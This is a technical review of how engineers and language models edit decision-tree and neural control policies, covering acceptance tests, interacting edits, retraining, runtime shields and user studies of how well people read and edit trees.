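An and colleagues deliberately let the rule set only the direction of a correction, not its size, and they accept that the edited setpoints may overheat or overcool a room. The finished controllers used less energy than the building's standard controller in both cities. But they don't compare the Tucson tree before and after its 88 corrections, so the effect of the edits on comfort and energy is unknown.

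### A line for Seaquest and a test for Tennis

Besides the Pong repair, Kohler and colleagues describe two edits to INTERPRETER's programs, both of which add something at the top.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and is supposed to rescue divers. The 32-node program shot well but rarely brought a diver to the surface. Kohler and his co-authors added this at the start:

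```
if diver_0.x > 0:
    return "UP"
```

The share of episodes with at least one rescued diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. The edit adds only one condition, but the program checks it before every other rule, so it overrides the rest of the program whenever it holds.

The text gives no game score for the edited program, so the edit's effect on scoring is unclear. Nearly all the other actions in the program fire a missile as well as moving, but "UP" only moves. The submarine therefore stops shooting on every trip to the surface, and shooting enemies earns points. According to *Graying the black box* (2016), an enemy is worth 20 points at the start of the game, while divers bring points only once the player surfaces with six. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) describes the scoring differently, with points and a full supply of oxygen for surfacing with any diver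 on board. It adds that surfacing with a diver while there is plenty of oxygen makes the game needlessly harder. The edit may have lowered the score, raised it by keeping the submarine alive for longer, or done both in different episodes.

A more careful edit would use the 2023 paper's own rule for surfacing, which allows the submarine to surface with six divers, with at least one diver when oxygen is low, or with none when oxygen is very low. This branch needs readings for the oxygen level and the number of divers on board. Kohler and colleagues point out that a program can't use the oxygen bar unless it is among the readings. An engineer can add a test in a minute, but adding a missing reading means changing the software that supplies the tree's readings.

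The printed line also refers to `diver_0`, while the rest of the program capitalizes names, as in `Diver_1`. Anyone repeating the edit should check that the name refers to a diver on board, not one in the water. Otherwise the submarine might head for the surface whenever a diver comes into view.

In Tennis, players change ends during the game, and no single program with up to 64 nodes could match the teacher. Kohler and colleagues extracted one 32-node program for each end of the court and joined them by hand under a single test, which checks whether the player's vertical position minus the opponent's is above zero. The joined program beat both the 32-node and the 64-node versions. It was about the same size as the 64-node version, so the improvement over that version didn't come from extra nodes. The hand-written test identified which end the player was on, so each half could specialise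 in one end.

A person supplied only the joining test, because both halves came from new rounds of distillation. The approach suits tasks that divide into clear phases. For instance, an engineer could give LunarLander separate trees for free flight and ground contact, with a leg-contact test above them.

### Edits by language models

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues listed automatic repair of tree policies as future work. Researchers have since automated part of this with language models, which generate candidate changes that ordinary code accepts or rejects.

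*Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies this to robots and text-based household games. Its policy is a set of typed rules instead of a tree, but its edits resemble new branches. In one example, the agent holds an object in front of a closed cabinet and keeps trying to put it inside. The edit adds a rule to open the cabinet if the agent is holding the object, has reached the right place and finds the door closed. The system keeps the rule only if the closed-cabinet cases improve and other cases, such as placing things in open containers, do not get worse.

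Three rounds of edits took the household game from no successes to all 134 test games:

| Round | What the edits added | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | picking up and placing | 0 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| 2 | using a light | 0 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| 3 | cleaning, heating and cooling | 0 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

No earlier success turned into a failure. But the policy started out empty, so each round filled a gap and had little existing behavior to disrupt. A trained tree already has an action for every state, so every edit replaces part of the existing policy.

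*SemTree* (2026) edits decision trees that apply written policies to cases such as product listings, rather than trees that control a system. An editor model changes single nodes and is trained on how much each session improves the tree. Before this training, it failed to improve the starting tree in either evaluation session. Afterwards, it raised the tree's result on development cases from 64.5% to 73.4% in one session and to 70.2% in the other. A controller would be harder to edit this way, because changing one decision also changes the states it encounters later.

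Neural networks can now be edited directly to a limited extent, although Roth and his co-authors wrote in 2021 that nobody could modify one as they had modified their trees. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026), seven copies of the language model Claude Opus each tried to repair one fault in a robot's neural network by calculating new weights, without retraining. Each copy had 96 practice episodes, and the researchers scored the results on 64 trials that the copies never saw. One copy found a change to 1,024 values that applies only when the robot is about to open its gripper too early. This change raised successes from 11 to 27 of 64. Two other edits made no clear difference, and four copies submitted the network unchanged.

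Editing a network in this way is therefore possible, but much less reliable than changing a leaf. In a stacking task from the paper, an edit removed the wrong decision it targeted, but the robot still failed because it couldn't place the third cube precisely enough. Changing a tree's decisions can't supply a missing skill either. If the tree has no action that turns the craft gently, changing its thresholds won't create one, which is why the oscillation fix needed four new actions.

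### When to accept an edit

An edited tree should replace the old one only if it meets four conditions:

1. The target measure improves by the amount set in advance, on runs that played no part in designing the edit.
2. The average return is not worse by more than a margin set in advance.
3. No earlier edge case that passed now fails.
4. Every proof for the old tree also goes through for the new one.

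Fresh runs matter in the first condition because an engineer can easily fit an edit to the few runs that showed the fault. The split into 96 practice episodes and 64 unseen trials is a good example to follow.

The second condition is a non-inferiority test, which is also how Ringer and Tokic describe the check after each pruning step. Comparing two averages isn't enough, because a worse tree can get lucky. If d is the new average minus the old one and SE is the standard error of that difference, the edit passes with 95% confidence if

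d − 1.645 × SE > −margin.

The smaller the allowed drop in average score, the more episodes are needed to test an edit. Ringer and Tokic's LunarLander tree had a spread of 58 points. If that is the spread between single episodes and the margin is 10 points, each tree needs about 420 episodes for an edit that is as good as the original to pass four times out of five. A margin of 20 points needs about 105. Starting both trees from the same states usually reduces these numbers, because hard starts then affect both averages. The margin should be measured from the original tree, not the latest version. Otherwise, five successive edits could each lose 9 points and pass the 10-point margin, leaving the tree 45 points worse.

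The third condition applies to each case separately because an average can hide new failures. The successful network edit above fixed 22 trials but broke six that had worked before, and this net gain would pass a check of average success. Six new failures may be tolerable if a robot drops a cube, but for a lander they could be six crashes in conditions that used to be safe. Cao and colleagues require that the overall result on protected cases doesn't fall, which is less strict than comparing case by case because it would still allow one new failure for each new success. If a case involves random wind or terrain, both trees should run it with the same set of seeds, and the engineer has to decide beforehand how many failures count as failing the case.

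The fourth condition is quick to meet for rules about single decisions, since a program like the one by An and colleagues can recheck every leaf after each edit. Proofs over many steps take longer, but they have to be redone after a threshold changes because the old proof doesn't cover the new tree.

With the root at 7 m, the four-leaf edit gives a descent of 8.2 s, every permitted start still ends in a safe landing, and the proof succeeds. But suppose the old test set includes a descent from rest with an engine that has lost a fifth of its thrust. The original tree passes that test, while the edited tree fails it by hitting the ground at about 3.2 m/s, so the edit does not meet the rule's third condition.

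No value of the root threshold meets both requirements. With the weak engine, the threshold must be at least 9.22 m for every start to be safe, but the descent from rest with a healthy engine then takes 9.9 s, which exceeds the 9 s target. The engineer can relax the target, drop the weak-engine case if the craft's specification doesn't call for it, or look for a second edit, which may interact with the first. Dropping the case may be legitimate, but it changes the requirements, so someone with the authority to change them should approve it.

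The record has to show this too. Each edit in Kintsugi lists the rule changed, the kind of operation, the new content, the evidence, the measure that should improve and the cases to protect. For the small lander, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 2, based on version 1 |
| Fault and evidence | descent from rest takes 12.4 s; the replay shows 6.2 s at about 1 m/s |
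| Change | root threshold from 12 m to 7 m |
| Predicted effect | coasts instead of firing above 7 m and up to 12 m, at speeds above 1 and up to 6 m/s |
| Target | less than 9 s from rest |
| Result | 8.2 s; highest touchdown speed 1.2 m/s |
| Old tests | weak engine newly fails at about 3.2 m/s |
| Proof | goes through, for a healthy engine only |
| Decision | rejected |

Kintsugi also logs rejected edits. This saves time when several people maintain a tree, because the next engineer who notices the slow descent will probably think of lowering the same threshold, and can see from the log that this edit was already rejected.

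## How hand edits fail, and when to retrain or add a guard

A hand edit changes the tree's action only in a region that an engineer can write down beforehand, but its effects in the closed loop extend beyond that region. The first changed action sends the craft into a state it would not otherwise have reached, and the rules that apply there may never have been trained or tested on such a state. Two edits that are harmless on their own can therefore cause a crash when combined.

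### Two safe edits that crash together

Suppose one engineer lowers the small lander's root threshold from 12 to 7 m, and a colleague raises the upper speed limit from 6 to 8 m/s. Both want a faster descent. Each starts from the original tree and tests only their own change, with a healthy engine.

| Root threshold | Upper speed limit | Time from rest | Highest touchdown speed |
|---|---|---|---|
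| 12 m | 6 m/s | 12.4 s | 1.2 m/s |
| 7 m | 6 m/s | 8.2 s | 1.2 m/s |
| 12 m | 8 m/s | 7.5 s | 1.2 m/s |
| 7 m | 8 m/s | crashes | about 5.5 m/s |

With both edits, the craft reaches 7 m at about 8 m/s. Braking over 7 m lowers the square of its speed by 2 × 3 × 7 = 42, so it hits the ground at √(64 − 42) = 4.7 m/s. In the worst case, the control delay makes a craft just above 7 m at 8 m/s coast for one more step. It drops 0.81 m and speeds up to 8.2 m/s, so it hits the ground at √(67.24 − 37.14) = 5.5 m/s.

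The two edits conflict because they use the same safety margin. In the original tree, the final braking starts no lower than 11.39 m and takes at most 6.33 m, which leaves a margin of about 5.06 m. Lowering the threshold uses 5 m of that. Raising the speed limit also uses 5 m, because it adds 4.8 m to the braking distance and 0.2 m to the drop during the last coasting step. Each engineer's tree is safe by 6 cm, but neither engineer can see that the other has used the same 5 m.

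Every permitted start crashes the merged tree at more than 4 m/s, so a single run would have exposed the fault. Whoever finishes second has to apply the edit to the current tree, not the one it was designed for, and rerun all the tests. It also helps to record the condition that links the thresholds. For a root threshold H and an upper speed limit V, every landing is safe if

H ≥ ((V + 0.2)² − 2²) / 6 + 0.1V + 0.01.

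The lowest safe threshold is 6.35 m for a speed limit of 6 m/s, about 8.7 m for 7 m/s and 11.35 m for 8 m/s. Undoing an edit also requires checking the threshold against the limit. A root threshold of 5 m is safe with a limit of 5 m/s, but if someone restores the old limit of 6 m/s, the craft can hit the ground at 3.5 m/s.

There is experimental evidence for such reversals, though not from control trees. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Local Edits, Global Ripples*, edited the written instructions of a language-model agent that builds software workflows. One edit told the agent to look up identifiers only for newly added resources. By itself, this edit slightly raised the average reward on the training tasks. When added to four accepted edits, it cut the success rate on another set of tasks from 35.4% to zero. An earlier edit required the agent to find real identifiers, but the new one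 exempted those already in the faulty input, so outdated values remained. The size of the reversal is uncertain because the two measurements used different tasks, but the logs show the conflict between the two edits.

Mao and colleagues therefore test each edit on top of all those accepted so far. They also found that keeping more edits did not clearly improve the agent. In one comparison, the agent succeeded in 70.9% of trials with the single edit kept by a strict acceptance rule, and in 69.2% with the four kept by a tolerant rule.

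Another useful test is to check what state the controller is in after an edited rule has run. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) describes a test of this kind for programs that play a survival game. The new routine runs first, the old policy takes over from wherever it stops, and the test measures how often the goal is still achieved. For a tree, an engineer can record the states in which control passes from the edited leaf to neighbouring leaves, and check whether those leaves have handled such states before.

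### Other failures and their signs

| Failure | How it shows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Switching at a moved boundary | the log alternates between two leaves, with more engine starts | reasoning |
| Newly active leaves | a rarely used leaf suddenly handles many steps | reasoning, with indirect evidence from neural networks |
| An edit fitted to the test set | the gain shrinks on new starts | reasoning, with measurements of how much repeated runs vary |
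| Losses elsewhere | old passes turn into failures, or the return drops | experiments |
| One fault in hundreds of leaves | the list of leaves to change keeps growing | experiments |
| A fault that no reading can express | identical readings need different actions | reasoning, with one related experiment |

**Switching** starts when the action on each side of a boundary pushes the craft across to the other side. An engineer can reduce it by using two limits instead of one. If the small lander started its engine above 1.5 m/s and kept firing until it slowed to 0.5 m/s, it would need about six engine starts in the slow part of its descent instead of 25, and would still touch down at no more than 1.7 m/s. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) applies the same idea to a self-driving car, turning a correction on when an estimate of future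 safety falls below 0.3 and off only when the estimate exceeds 0.9. A tree has no memory, so it can do this only if the previous action is one of its readings.

**Newly active leaves** are a risk because the training data may have contained few states like the ones they now receive. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), a learned controller that was perfectly safe in its original environment was almost never safe after the researchers changed the environment. An edit usually shifts the states less than such a change does. Comparing each leaf's visits before and after the edit shows which leaves need new tests.

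**Fitting to the test set** is easy when results vary between runs. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, an unedited robot policy succeeded in 14 of 16 trials, then in 8 of 16 when rerun from the same starting conditions. An engineer who tries five edits on 16 runs each and keeps the best could easily be choosing a lucky one. By the paper's calculation, 64 paired trials reliably detect differences of about 19 percentage points or more, and 256 pairs detect differences of about 10 points or more.

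A fault can be spread over many leaves, and fixing it by hand can also make the policy worse elsewhere. Both happened with the edit in the previous section that stopped a robot from blocking people. When so many leaves need changing, it is usually better to fit a new tree with a method such as MSVIPER.

No root threshold could satisfy both tests at the end of the previous section because the tree has **a missing reading**. The right threshold depends on the engine's thrust, but the tree reads only height and speed, which can be identical for a healthy engine and a weak one. However, the engine fires briefly above 12 m on every descent, and each step of firing slows a healthy craft by 0.3 m/s and a weakened one by 0.2 m/s. If the tree also read the speed lost per firing step, it could apply the right threshold in time. The software can compute this reading for a while before any rule uses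 it, so the engineer can check it without changing the flight.

Sometimes there is no such reading to add. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, a robot arm kept dropping a mustard bottle on the way to a bin, and nothing in its recorded decisions predicted which grasps would hold.

### Retraining and tuning

A hand edit is the right repair if the fault sits in a few leaves, the available readings are enough to describe it, and the old tests are easy to rerun. If the fault is spread across much of the tree or the controller lacks a skill, retraining is more promising. A guard makes sense when one clearly stated kind of accident must not happen, whatever the controller does.

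| Repair | Cost | Guarantee | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand edit | minutes, then all the tests | none until the proofs are redone | may clash with other edits |
| Retraining with a changed reward | a full training run and a new reading of the tree | none | can lose old abilities |
| Fine-tuning from counterexamples | a model of the dynamics and repeated verification | a proof, if the verifier succeeds | can lower the return |
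| Tuning thresholds automatically | many simulator runs | none beyond the starts used | tends to use up safety margins |
| Runtime guard | a model to build it, and a check at every step | safety, as far as the model is right | can lower the return, and has to stay in place |

The obvious way to change a reward is to add a penalty for accidents. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) tried penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 on five simulated tasks, including cruise control and an oil pump. Larger penalties made the controllers safer but didn't guarantee safety. When the task was to keep a ball bouncing, the learned controller was still unsafe with a penalty of 1,000 for letting the ball stop.

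Retraining can also break more than it fixes. Guan and Li tested a neural driving policy in 1,708 simulated traffic scenarios, and it drove unsafely in 244 of them. They compared retraining all the policy's weights with a local correction that acts only when the car is in danger but can still recover.

| Version | Unsafe scenarios repaired | Safe scenarios made unsafe | Safe in total |
|---|---|---|---|
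| Original | – | – | 1,464 |
| Retrained | 111 of 244 | 593 of 1,464 | 982 |
| Local correction | 117 of 244 | 13 of 1,464 | 1,568 |

The retrained policy repaired almost as many scenarios as the local correction, but it was far less safe overall than the policy it replaced. This may be partly because its training data contained only scenarios that the original policy drove unsafely. VESPA, the fine-tuning method for trees, starts half of its episodes from ordinary states so that the tree doesn't forget how to handle them, but the return of its CartPole trees still fell.

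*Interpretable Optimal Stopping* (2018) describes a tree policy in four parts: its shape, the reading that each node tests, the thresholds and the leaf actions. Automatic tuning changes only the thresholds, searching for the values with the best average reward. It can account for interactions between thresholds because it moves them all together, but it can't add a missing branch or reading.

A tuner can also choose settings that fail from starting states it didn't test. If it tests only the small lander's descent from rest, it could choose a root threshold of 12.5 m and an upper speed limit of 9 m/s. From rest, the craft never exceeds 8.4 m/s, so the limit has no effect, and the craft lands safely after 7.5 s. But a craft that starts at 4 m/s reaches 9.2 m/s and hits the ground at 2.8 m/s.

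### Runtime guards

The usual runtime guard is a shield, the kind of action filter that Rieder and colleagues explained with trees. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places to put one. A shield in front of the controller lets it choose only from safe actions, while a shield behind it replaces any unsafe action it chooses.

For the small lander, one line is enough. Let

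q = v² − 6h.

A step of firing leaves q unchanged, and a step of coasting raises it by v + 0.1. At the ground h is zero, so q is then the square of the touchdown speed and must be no more than 4. The guard lets the craft coast only if

q + v + 0.1 ≤ 4,

and otherwise fires the engine. All permitted starts have a q of −164 or less, and no step that the guard allows can take q above 4. The craft therefore can't touch down faster than 2 m/s, whatever tree is flying it. Even the tree with both edits lands safely behind this guard, in about 6.5 s from rest.

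The proof covers the guard, not the tree, so engineers can keep editing the tree without redoing the proof. But the proof still depends on the model's accuracy. If the altimeter reads 1 m too high, the guard can allow a touchdown at √10 = 3.2 m/s. An engine weaker than modeled can also cause a hard landing, because the guard intervenes only when full braking is needed. Engineers normally add a margin so that the guard intervenes earlier.

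This guard also doesn't make the craft land, so a craft that hovers after an edit will keep hovering. *Follow the STARs* (2025) found the same limitation on LunarLander, where a safety shield can prevent crashes but doesn't get the craft onto the pad. The researchers added a second kind of shield that steers the craft to the pad.

Few machines allow such a short formula. Brorholt and colleagues divide the possible states into small cells and simulate each action from several points in each cell. They then repeatedly remove the cells from which every action may lead out of the safe set. For the bouncing ball, this took 19 minutes, compared with 41 hours for a method that calculates guaranteed sets. However, the simulations may miss a dangerous transition. With only two sample points per dimension and a coarser grid, the shield failed to prevent an unsafe run. With four points and a finer grid,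 there were no unsafe runs in a million trials in which the controller chose its actions at random, which is strong statistical evidence of safety but not a proof.

Such a shield can itself be a decision tree. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions, which reduced a bouncing-ball shield from 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions. When the ball was described by its energy and speed instead of its height and speed, 79 regions were enough. The lander's q works similarly, combining height and speed into the one quantity that determines whether the craft can stop in time.

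Guards work best if the controller trains with them. In the 2023 cruise-control experiments by Brorholt and colleagues, a controller trained with a guard (a "shield" in their terms) had a 39.2% lower cost than one that got its guard after training. An edited tree usually lacks this advantage because it was trained without the guard. When a guard added after training overrides an action, it may have several safe replacements to choose from. Choosing the lowest-cost one reduced the cost by 5.3% but increased the number of interventions by 29.1%, probably because low-cost actions keep the car closer to the limit.

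The disadvantage of training with a guard, or shield, is that the policy learns to rely on the shield's interventions, as *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking* (2024) reports. Policies trained on both the task and the safety rule needed far fewer interventions. König and colleagues add that the shield has to stay in place for as long as the controller runs.

Shields add a modest amount of computation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes its shield once, before training, then only looks up the permitted actions at each step. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the total overhead during training never exceeded 15%. For small onboard computers, *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) uses a simple linear controller as the fallback. The shield switches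 to it when the network's command differs from the linear controller's by more than a set threshold.

The loss in performance from adding a guard can matter more. In the 2019 experiments on model predictive shielding, the guarded controller earned less reward than the unguarded one in the original environment, where both were perfectly safe. The guard improved safety only when the environment changed.

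### Editing a neural network

The automated repair of a robot's network in the previous section showed that trees are no longer the only policies people can edit. Six trials broke after that repair, but the repair may not be the cause, because *Distilling Instructions into Weights* reports that rerunning unchanged weights in this simulator flips about a third of the outcomes.

The researchers' own edit worked much better. When instructed to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", the robot kept dropping the cube before reaching the bowl. The researchers replayed 21 of these early releases with other wordings, and nearly all of them disappeared when the instruction made it explicit that the cube goes in the bowl. The network could evidently do the task but processed the original wording incorrectly. The researchers calculated how the clearer wording changed the network's internal signals,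 then altered the weights so that the original wording had the same effect.

Successes rose from 27 to 106 of 128 trials, with 81 trials fixed and two broken. A random change of the same size brought no improvement. The method needs an input on which the network already behaves correctly. Where no such input exists, the paper recommends training. Only one of the seven automated editors succeeded, and it was working on the misread instruction, which fits this advice.

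Trees still have an important advantage because an engineer can list the states that an edit will affect. Nobody could do this beforehand for the successful network edit, which changed 13.4% of the network's stored values. The edit unexpectedly helped the robot pick up a pair of glasses and put a cube to the left of a bowl, but not to the right. Such an edit could also unexpectedly make the robot worse at other tasks.

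Guan and Li get closer to that for a network by leaving the original weights alone and adding a separate correction branch that a gate switches on and off. While the gate is closed, the output is exactly the original one. In scenarios that the original policy already drove safely, the correction was active only 1.19% of the time. The car can in theory recover from every state in which the gate opens, but in practice neural networks estimate where the gate should open, and more than half of the unsafe scenarios stayed unsafe.

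### Trees that language models write and revise

Language models can also take over editing policy trees, as they did for the rule-based policies in the previous section. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the policy from scratch for the cooking game Overcooked-AI. The policy uses one tree to predict what the partner will do next and another to pick an action that fits the prediction.

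The language model turns both trees into Python code, and the program plays the game. The model then uses a log of the run to identify a harmful branch and suggest a change for the next version. The system keeps a new version if it scores at least as well as the best one so far. The finished tree plays without the language model, which cut the time per decision by 97.1% compared with two methods that call a model during play.

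The trees earned 35.4% more reward than the average of eight other methods, but only about 6% more than the best of them. Both figures are averaged over the two player positions.

| Kitchen | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 162 | 181 |
| Coordination ring | 151 | 164 |
| Counter circuit | 102 | 117 |
| Asymmetric advantages | 243 | 257 |
| Forced coordination | 51 | 49 |

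Without revision, the trees performed about as well as the two methods that consult a model during play. Revision improved performance by 8% on average and helped in four of the five kitchens. It did not help in the kitchen where the players must pass every ingredient across a counter. A failure there often depends on what both players do, so it may be harder to trace to a single branch.

The acceptance rule compares only one overall score, which is weaker than the case-by-case check in the previous section. The model is supposed to leave sound branches alone, but it regenerates the whole tree each round. Comparing the old and new trees leaf by leaf would show whether those branches changed.

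## What studies show about people reading and editing trees

A person usually has to judge an edit, whoever proposes it, and must be able to read the tree to do so. Researchers have tested how well people read trees, but they often use "interpretable" for four different abilities: predicting the controller's action, explaining it, spotting a fault, and making a change that helps.

The small lander with its root threshold at 6 m shows that predicting a tree's action can be much easier than spotting its fault. Almost anyone can predict that a craft at 5 m, falling at 4 m/s, will fire its engine. To explain the action, a reader has to name the tests that mattered, which at this speed are those on both height and speed. The fault is harder to spot because nothing in the printed tree shows that braking can start too late. To repair it, the reader has to work out that the threshold must be at least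 6.35 m.

Five studies had people read, use or edit a model. Silva et al. and Kohler et al. collected opinions on readable policies in the papers that introduced their methods, and Paleja et al. let people edit their AI partner in the cooking game Overcooked-AI. The other two studies did not involve controllers. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan et al., 2018) tested how people use a formula that predicts apartment prices. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai et al., 2026) let people edit trees that sort either people or houses into two classes.

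| Study | Participants | What they saw | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | 15 people | a CartPole tree, a rule list and a simplified network | time to predict actions; ratings |
| Kohler and colleagues | 19 machine-learning practitioners | four Pong policies, one of them a tree program | ratings only |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 3,800 laypeople | price formulas with two or eight inputs | prediction; correction of the model's mistakes |
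| Chen and colleagues | 43 students | trees with up to 16 leaves | prediction; effect of edits on accuracy; ratings |
| Paleja and colleagues | 50 people, mostly engineering students | trees with two or three leaves, which could grow to 16 | effect of edits on the team's score; ratings |

### Predicting the action

Silva and colleagues gave each participant three CartPole policies: a hard tree, a rule list and a neural network. For each policy, participants worked out the action in five states. The researchers had removed the network's activation functions and limited its weights to two values so that people could do the arithmetic. Participants still finished faster with the tree and the list, and rated both as more usable and interpretable than the network (p < 0.0001 for each comparison). When they saw the full network afterwards, they said they would have abandoned the task. The published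 results show that a tree is quicker and less frustrating to trace, but they don't include how many predictions were right, so participants may still have traced it wrongly.

Chen and colleagues counted how often participants correctly predicted a model's answers. In three tasks of 20 cases each, the model classified whether a person has a high income, whether a house sells for a high price, and whether a patient has heart disease. Participants predicted each answer twice, before and after the model's tree appeared on the screen. Fifteen people could only view the tree, 14 edited it by hand, and 14 edited it with help from an algorithm.

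| Task | Viewers, tree hidden / shown | Hand editors, tree hidden / shown | Editors with the algorithm, tree hidden / shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6% / 77.1% | 80.6% / 87.5% | 81.4% / 91.9% |
| House price | 61.6% / 61.9% | 82.5% / 89.6% | 80.6% / 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5% / 74.4% | 89.2% / 92.8% | 84.4% / 93.9% |

The viewers scored only 62% on house prices with the tree in front of them, no better than without it. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%. The trees matched the underlying model in about 97% of house-price cases, so a person who traced the tree should have scored close to that. The viewers can't have been tracing it reliably. The researchers had taught everyone a guideline tree that deliberately differed from the model's, and some viewers probably followed that or their own common sense. One complained that extra bedrooms led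 to a low price when they should have raised it.

The editors' higher scores are less impressive than they look, because the editors were predicting rules they had written or revised themselves, which is different from understanding someone else's. An engineer who takes over a distilled tree is in the same position as the viewers, at least at first.

Some studies combine accuracy with confidence, which can make an explanation look more helpful than it is. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), participants compared tree and text explanations and answered four prediction questions in each of two phases. The score was

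Σ c₂ₙ δ₂ₙ − Σ c₁ₙ δ₁ₙ,

where c is the participant's confidence in answer n, from 0.2 to 1, and δ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose someone gets three of four answers right in both phases, and their confidence rises from 0.4 to 1. Their score is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, although they predict no better than before. The researchers also counted correct answers separately, which avoids this problem.

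### Explanations and ratings

None of the five studies in the first table graded explanations written by participants. The closest measure is usually a rating. Kohler and colleagues showed 19 practitioners four Pong policies: a program from their own method, INTERPRETER, a set of polynomial equations, a long rule list, and a policy in first-order logic. Participants rated each policy from 0 to 10 on whether they could see which readings mattered, whether they could follow how the policy used them, whether they trusted it, and whether they could easily correct it. INTERPRETER's program ranked first on all four.

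These ratings are weak evidence that people can do any of these things. The instructions said that participants did not have to read the policies carefully, only to understand the principle of each. Nobody had to predict an action or correct a program. The form also asked for participants' names, which may have led some of them to give higher ratings. One condition in the Pong program printed in the same paper tests the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. If participants rated that version, a high trust score would mean that they had missed the fault. Kohler and his co-authors found and repaired the fault, which shows only that the method's inventors could correct a program of six conditions.

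Ratings can still be informative when participants also complete a task. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched two AI agents search for disaster victims. They read explanations of the agents' behaviour, judged whether each explanation was reasonable and helpful, and predicted the agent's next move. If a reader finds an explanation convincing but predicts the wrong move, probably either the reader has misunderstood the agent or the explanation is wrong.

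### Spotting a mistake

The strongest evidence on spotting mistakes comes from experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of a model. The model multiplied each input by a fixed weight and added the results. Each participant saw a version with either two or eight inputs, and the formula was either visible or hidden. All participants saw the same apartments and the same price predictions, so any difference between the groups came from the presentation.

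The first experiment split 1,250 participants about evenly among these four groups and a fifth group that had no model. They practised on 10 apartments and then judged 12 new ones. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were far too high.

People who saw the two-input formula best predicted the model's output. But they followed the model no more closely than other participants did on ordinary apartments, where its estimates were better than their own. On the two odd apartments, people who could see a formula were less likely to correct the model's mistakes than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower, more typical US prices gave similar results.

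The other two experiments suggest why, and how to avoid the problem. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model's. Those with a visible formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw an on-screen note that the odd apartments were unusual, and for them the disadvantage of a visible formula essentially disappeared. The researchers think the details of the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. A later check of the first two experiments fits this explanation, since people who saw all eight inputs and their weights were the worst at predicting the model's output.

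The participants were laypeople working with price formulas, so engineers reading a tree may behave differently. But both remedies take little effort. An engineer can write down the right action for a test state before looking at the tree's path. Software can flag states outside a leaf's usual range so that the reader notices them before focusing on the thresholds.

### Editing a partner in a cooking game

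Paleja and colleagues ran the only one of these studies in which people edited a tree trained by reinforcement learning and then worked with the result. Their 50 participants were aged 18 to 32 and mostly engineering students. Each played four rounds with an AI partner in each of two kitchens, trying to score as high as possible in the fourth. In one, Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the players, so they have to pass each other ingredients. In the other, Optional Collaboration, they can work separately, but a soup that mixes onions and tomatoes earns 50 points instead of 30.

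Ten people were in each group:

| Group | Partner | Between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | tree | the participant edits the tree |
| Automatic updating | tree | a program retrains the tree for five minutes and shows the result |
| Viewing | tree | the participant looks at the unchanged tree |
| Hidden tree | tree | the participant sees nothing |
| Network | neural network trained with many different partners | the participant sees nothing |

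After contextual pruning, the starting trees had two leaves in Forced Coordination and three in Optional Collaboration. The editing interface showed the tree as a diagram. Participants could add or remove tests, choose which reading a test used, and change the actions in a leaf or their probabilities. They had no time limit and could grow the tree to a depth of four.

The groups' scores in the fourth round differed significantly in both kitchens (χ²(4) = 20.85 in Forced Coordination and F(4, 38) = 18.93 in Optional Collaboration, both with p < 0.001). The main comparisons were as follows:

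| Comparison | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Network and editing | network better (p < 0.01) | no significant difference |
| Network and viewing | network better (p < 0.01) | network better (p < 0.01) |
| Editing and viewing | no significant difference | editing better |
| Improvement from round 1 to round 4 | none significant | editing and automatic updating (p < 0.01 each) |

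Being able to edit the tree helped in one of the two kitchens. In both, people who could see the tree but not edit it did no measurably better than people who had the same tree hidden from them. In Forced Coordination, the editing group's scores fell after the first round and recovered by the last. Several of its members beat the network group's best score in rounds three and four, although the group as a whole did worse.

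The network also started out stronger than the tree. With a simulated partner, it had averaged 403 points to the tree's 315 in Forced Coordination, and 295 to 171 in Optional Collaboration. In Optional Collaboration, people's edits to the tree apparently closed enough of the 124-point gap that the remaining difference was not statistically significant. But with only ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

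Every group in Optional Collaboration scored well below the 408 points of a simple hand-written strategy in which the players share ingredients and cook mixed soups. A strategy in which each player works alone scored 306. The comparison is slightly unfair because both scores came from teams of two scripted players, with no human. But the trained network scored below 306 even with its simulated partner, so human players weren't the only cause of the shortfall. If a person already knows a good strategy, writing it down may work better than training a policy and editing it.

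Participants who were more familiar with decision trees scored higher in the last round of Optional Collaboration and improved more over the four rounds. Usability scores for the interface averaged 58, with a spread of 28. Some participants rated it above 75, which counts as good, and others below 35, which counts as poor.

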